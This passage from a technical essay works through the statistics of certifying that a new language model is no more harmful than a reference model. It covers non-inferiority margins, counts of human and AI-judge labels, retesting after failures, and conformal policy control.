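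When harm is rare, the gap in J is a poor summary because it gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity. The developer should also calculate the bias itself, $\theta_N\delta_1+(1-\theta_N)\delta_f$. Even then, 1,000 labels per model leave a lot of uncertainty. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 54%, just enough to hide the one-point rise, would be statistically significant only about half the time. A fall in the false-alarm rate from 3% to 2.2% would be significant about one time in five. The diagnostic is useful as a warning that old calibration data no longer apply, but the decision should rest on the estimate of Δ, which stays valid whether or not the diagnostic detects a change.

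### Choosing a margin and counting labels

With a margin of zero, a new model that is exactly as harmful as the reference passes only with probability δ. At δ = 0.05, a developer who resubmitted an exact copy of the reference, with freshly sampled answers, would fail 95% of the time. That is correct for a test that must show no increase at all, because data can never distinguish a difference of exactly zero from a tiny rise. To pass reliably, the new model has to be noticeably safer. For example, if half of each model's harmful answers would fall on prompts where the other is also harmful when both have a 2% harm rate, then with perfect labels on 1,000 shared prompts, the new model's rate would have to drop from 2% to about 0.9% to pass 80% of the time.

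A positive margin gives an equally harmful model a reasonable chance. If both models have the same harm rate and the developer wants to rule out a rise of $M$ with 95% confidence and 80% power, the number of prompts with perfect labels is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,u}{M^2}.$$

For two models with harm rates of 2% and a one-point margin, these are the total numbers of human labels, counting both models:

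| Design | Human labels alone | Tuned PPI with 50,000 judge labels per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 4,850 | 3,600 |
| Same prompts, half the harm shared | 2,480 | 2,100 |

The judge in this table has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 on both models, and its errors on the two answers to a prompt are unrelated. Giving both models the same prompts saves more labels than adding the judge does. The developer's budget of 1,000 human labels covers only 500 shared prompts. With 500 prompts, an equally harmful fine-tuned model would pass about half the time, with or without the judge.

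Stratified sampling could in theory reduce the total to about 1,740 labels, even with different prompts. But the passed outputs labelled for each model would then include fewer than three harmful ones on average, which is too few for the normal approximation used to calculate all these figures. Halving the margin to half a point would multiply every total by about four.

A margin of one percentage point on a 2% harm rate permits a 50% increase, which many people would not call "no more harmful". The developer should therefore justify the margin before testing and state it beside the result. An absolute margin looks stricter than it is if the developer overestimates the reference's harm rate. If the developer expects a rate of 4%, one point appears to permit a 25% increase, but it permits a 50% increase if the true rate is 2%. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of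 cardiology trials, found that researchers had overestimated the event rate in the standard-care group for 56% of the endpoints where they reported an expected rate.

Margins also accumulate across releases. If each model may be one point worse than its predecessor, five releases could add five points of harm without failing a test. Comparing every release with the original reference prevents this.

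### Testing again after a failure

A developer whose model fails the test will usually retrain it and try again. Suppose five candidates are all too harmful, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 23% if the tests are independent and up to 25% if they are not. Using new prompts and labels each time doesn't solve this, because every attempt is another chance to pass a bad model.

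The guarantee from Chittepu and colleagues covers one candidate and one final test, so it does not cover a developer who reruns the procedure until it returns a model.

The developer can instead divide δ among the attempts. Five tests at 1% each keep the total risk at or below 5%. If the number of attempts is unknown, the developer can run the first test at 2.5%, the second at 1.25%, and keep halving. Stricter tests need more data. Testing at 1% instead of 5% raises the number of human labels required from the 2,480 in the table to about 4,000.

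Dividing δ also works when the developer reuses the test prompts, as long as the developer learns only that a candidate failed. Each retraining decision then depends on the test data only through the fact that all earlier candidates failed, so the developer could have written down the whole sequence of candidates in advance. This argument no longer holds if the developer reads the harmful answers and trains the next model on those prompts. That model will probably do better on the test prompts than on others, and no division of δ can correct for that, so it needs to be tested on new prompts.

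Human labels on the reference's outputs can be reused in several tests, but any sampling error carries over to all of them. If the reference happened to give 28 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts instead of the expected 20, its harm rate would be overestimated, and every later candidate would pass more easily.

Testing several candidates and releasing the one with the lowest estimated harm rate creates a similar problem. If five models all have a true harm rate of 3%, and people label 1,000 outputs from each, the lowest of the five estimates will be about 2.4% on average. The developer needs to test the chosen model again on fresh data, or account for all five comparisons.

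### Limiting how far the new model departs from the reference

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid choosing among finished candidates. They start with a reference model that is already safe enough and use its labelled outputs to decide how much of the new model's behaviour to allow. The resulting policy is

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)\propto\min\big(\pi_N(y\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_R(y\mid x)\big).$$

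The cap β limits how many times more likely an answer can become than it was under the reference, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A very small β gives back the reference, and a very large one gives the new model. To apply the cap, the system can draw an answer from the new model and, if its likelihood ratio exceeds β, reject it with some probability. After a rejection, it draws again.

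To choose β, the method estimates the capped policy's harm by reweighting the reference's labelled outputs. If the capped policy is five times as likely as the reference to produce an answer, that answer counts five times. The estimate also includes the worst possible loss for one future output. The method raises β from its smallest value and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit α. Because it uses only labels on the reference's outputs, the developer does not need new human labels for each new model.

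The guarantee is weaker than a high-confidence one. For a loss of 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and α below one half, the theorem states

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\le\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration output were replaced. The expectation averages over calibration data as well as prompts. A procedure that gave a 1% harm rate with half of all calibration sets and 5% with the other half would meet an average limit of 3%, although half of the models it released would break that limit. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only on average. The second term also matters for rare harm. If ε were 0.01, a 3% limit would become a guarantee of about 4%.

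The method assumes that the reference's true harm rate is at most α. To certify "no worse than the reference", the developer would have to set α at the reference's own rate, which it knows only approximately, and the new model would then have no room to depart from the reference. So this method needs some tolerance too. With 1,000 labelled outputs and β = 10, the allowance for one future output alone would take up about one percentage point, which is the whole gap between a 2% reference and a 3% limit.

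Long answers are another difficulty because small changes in token probabilities multiply. If the new model makes each of 300 tokens 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20 times as likely. The experiments used a language model with 14 million parameters that wrote sequences of 32 tokens, so they do not show how much useful change the cap would allow in a chatbot.

Those experiments also used loss labels that bypassed the hardest part of certifying harm. In the sequence task, a program checked whether each output met an artificial constraint. In the task of choosing training data for a regression model, the constraint came from a formula. Violations stayed near their limits in both tasks, but those limits were 20% or higher. A separate experiment labeled medical answers by checking individual claims against reference answers, but it tested a related method for filtering claims rather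 than one for controlling a policy.

If people label the outputs of a reference language model, changes in the judge's sensitivity would not affect the result, but if a judge supplies the loss labels, the theorem would limit only the average judged rate. The judge in the running example misses harm in 0.4% of the reference's outputs. With a cap of β = 10, the new policy could raise that share to 4% or more, and none of this missed harm would appear in the estimate.
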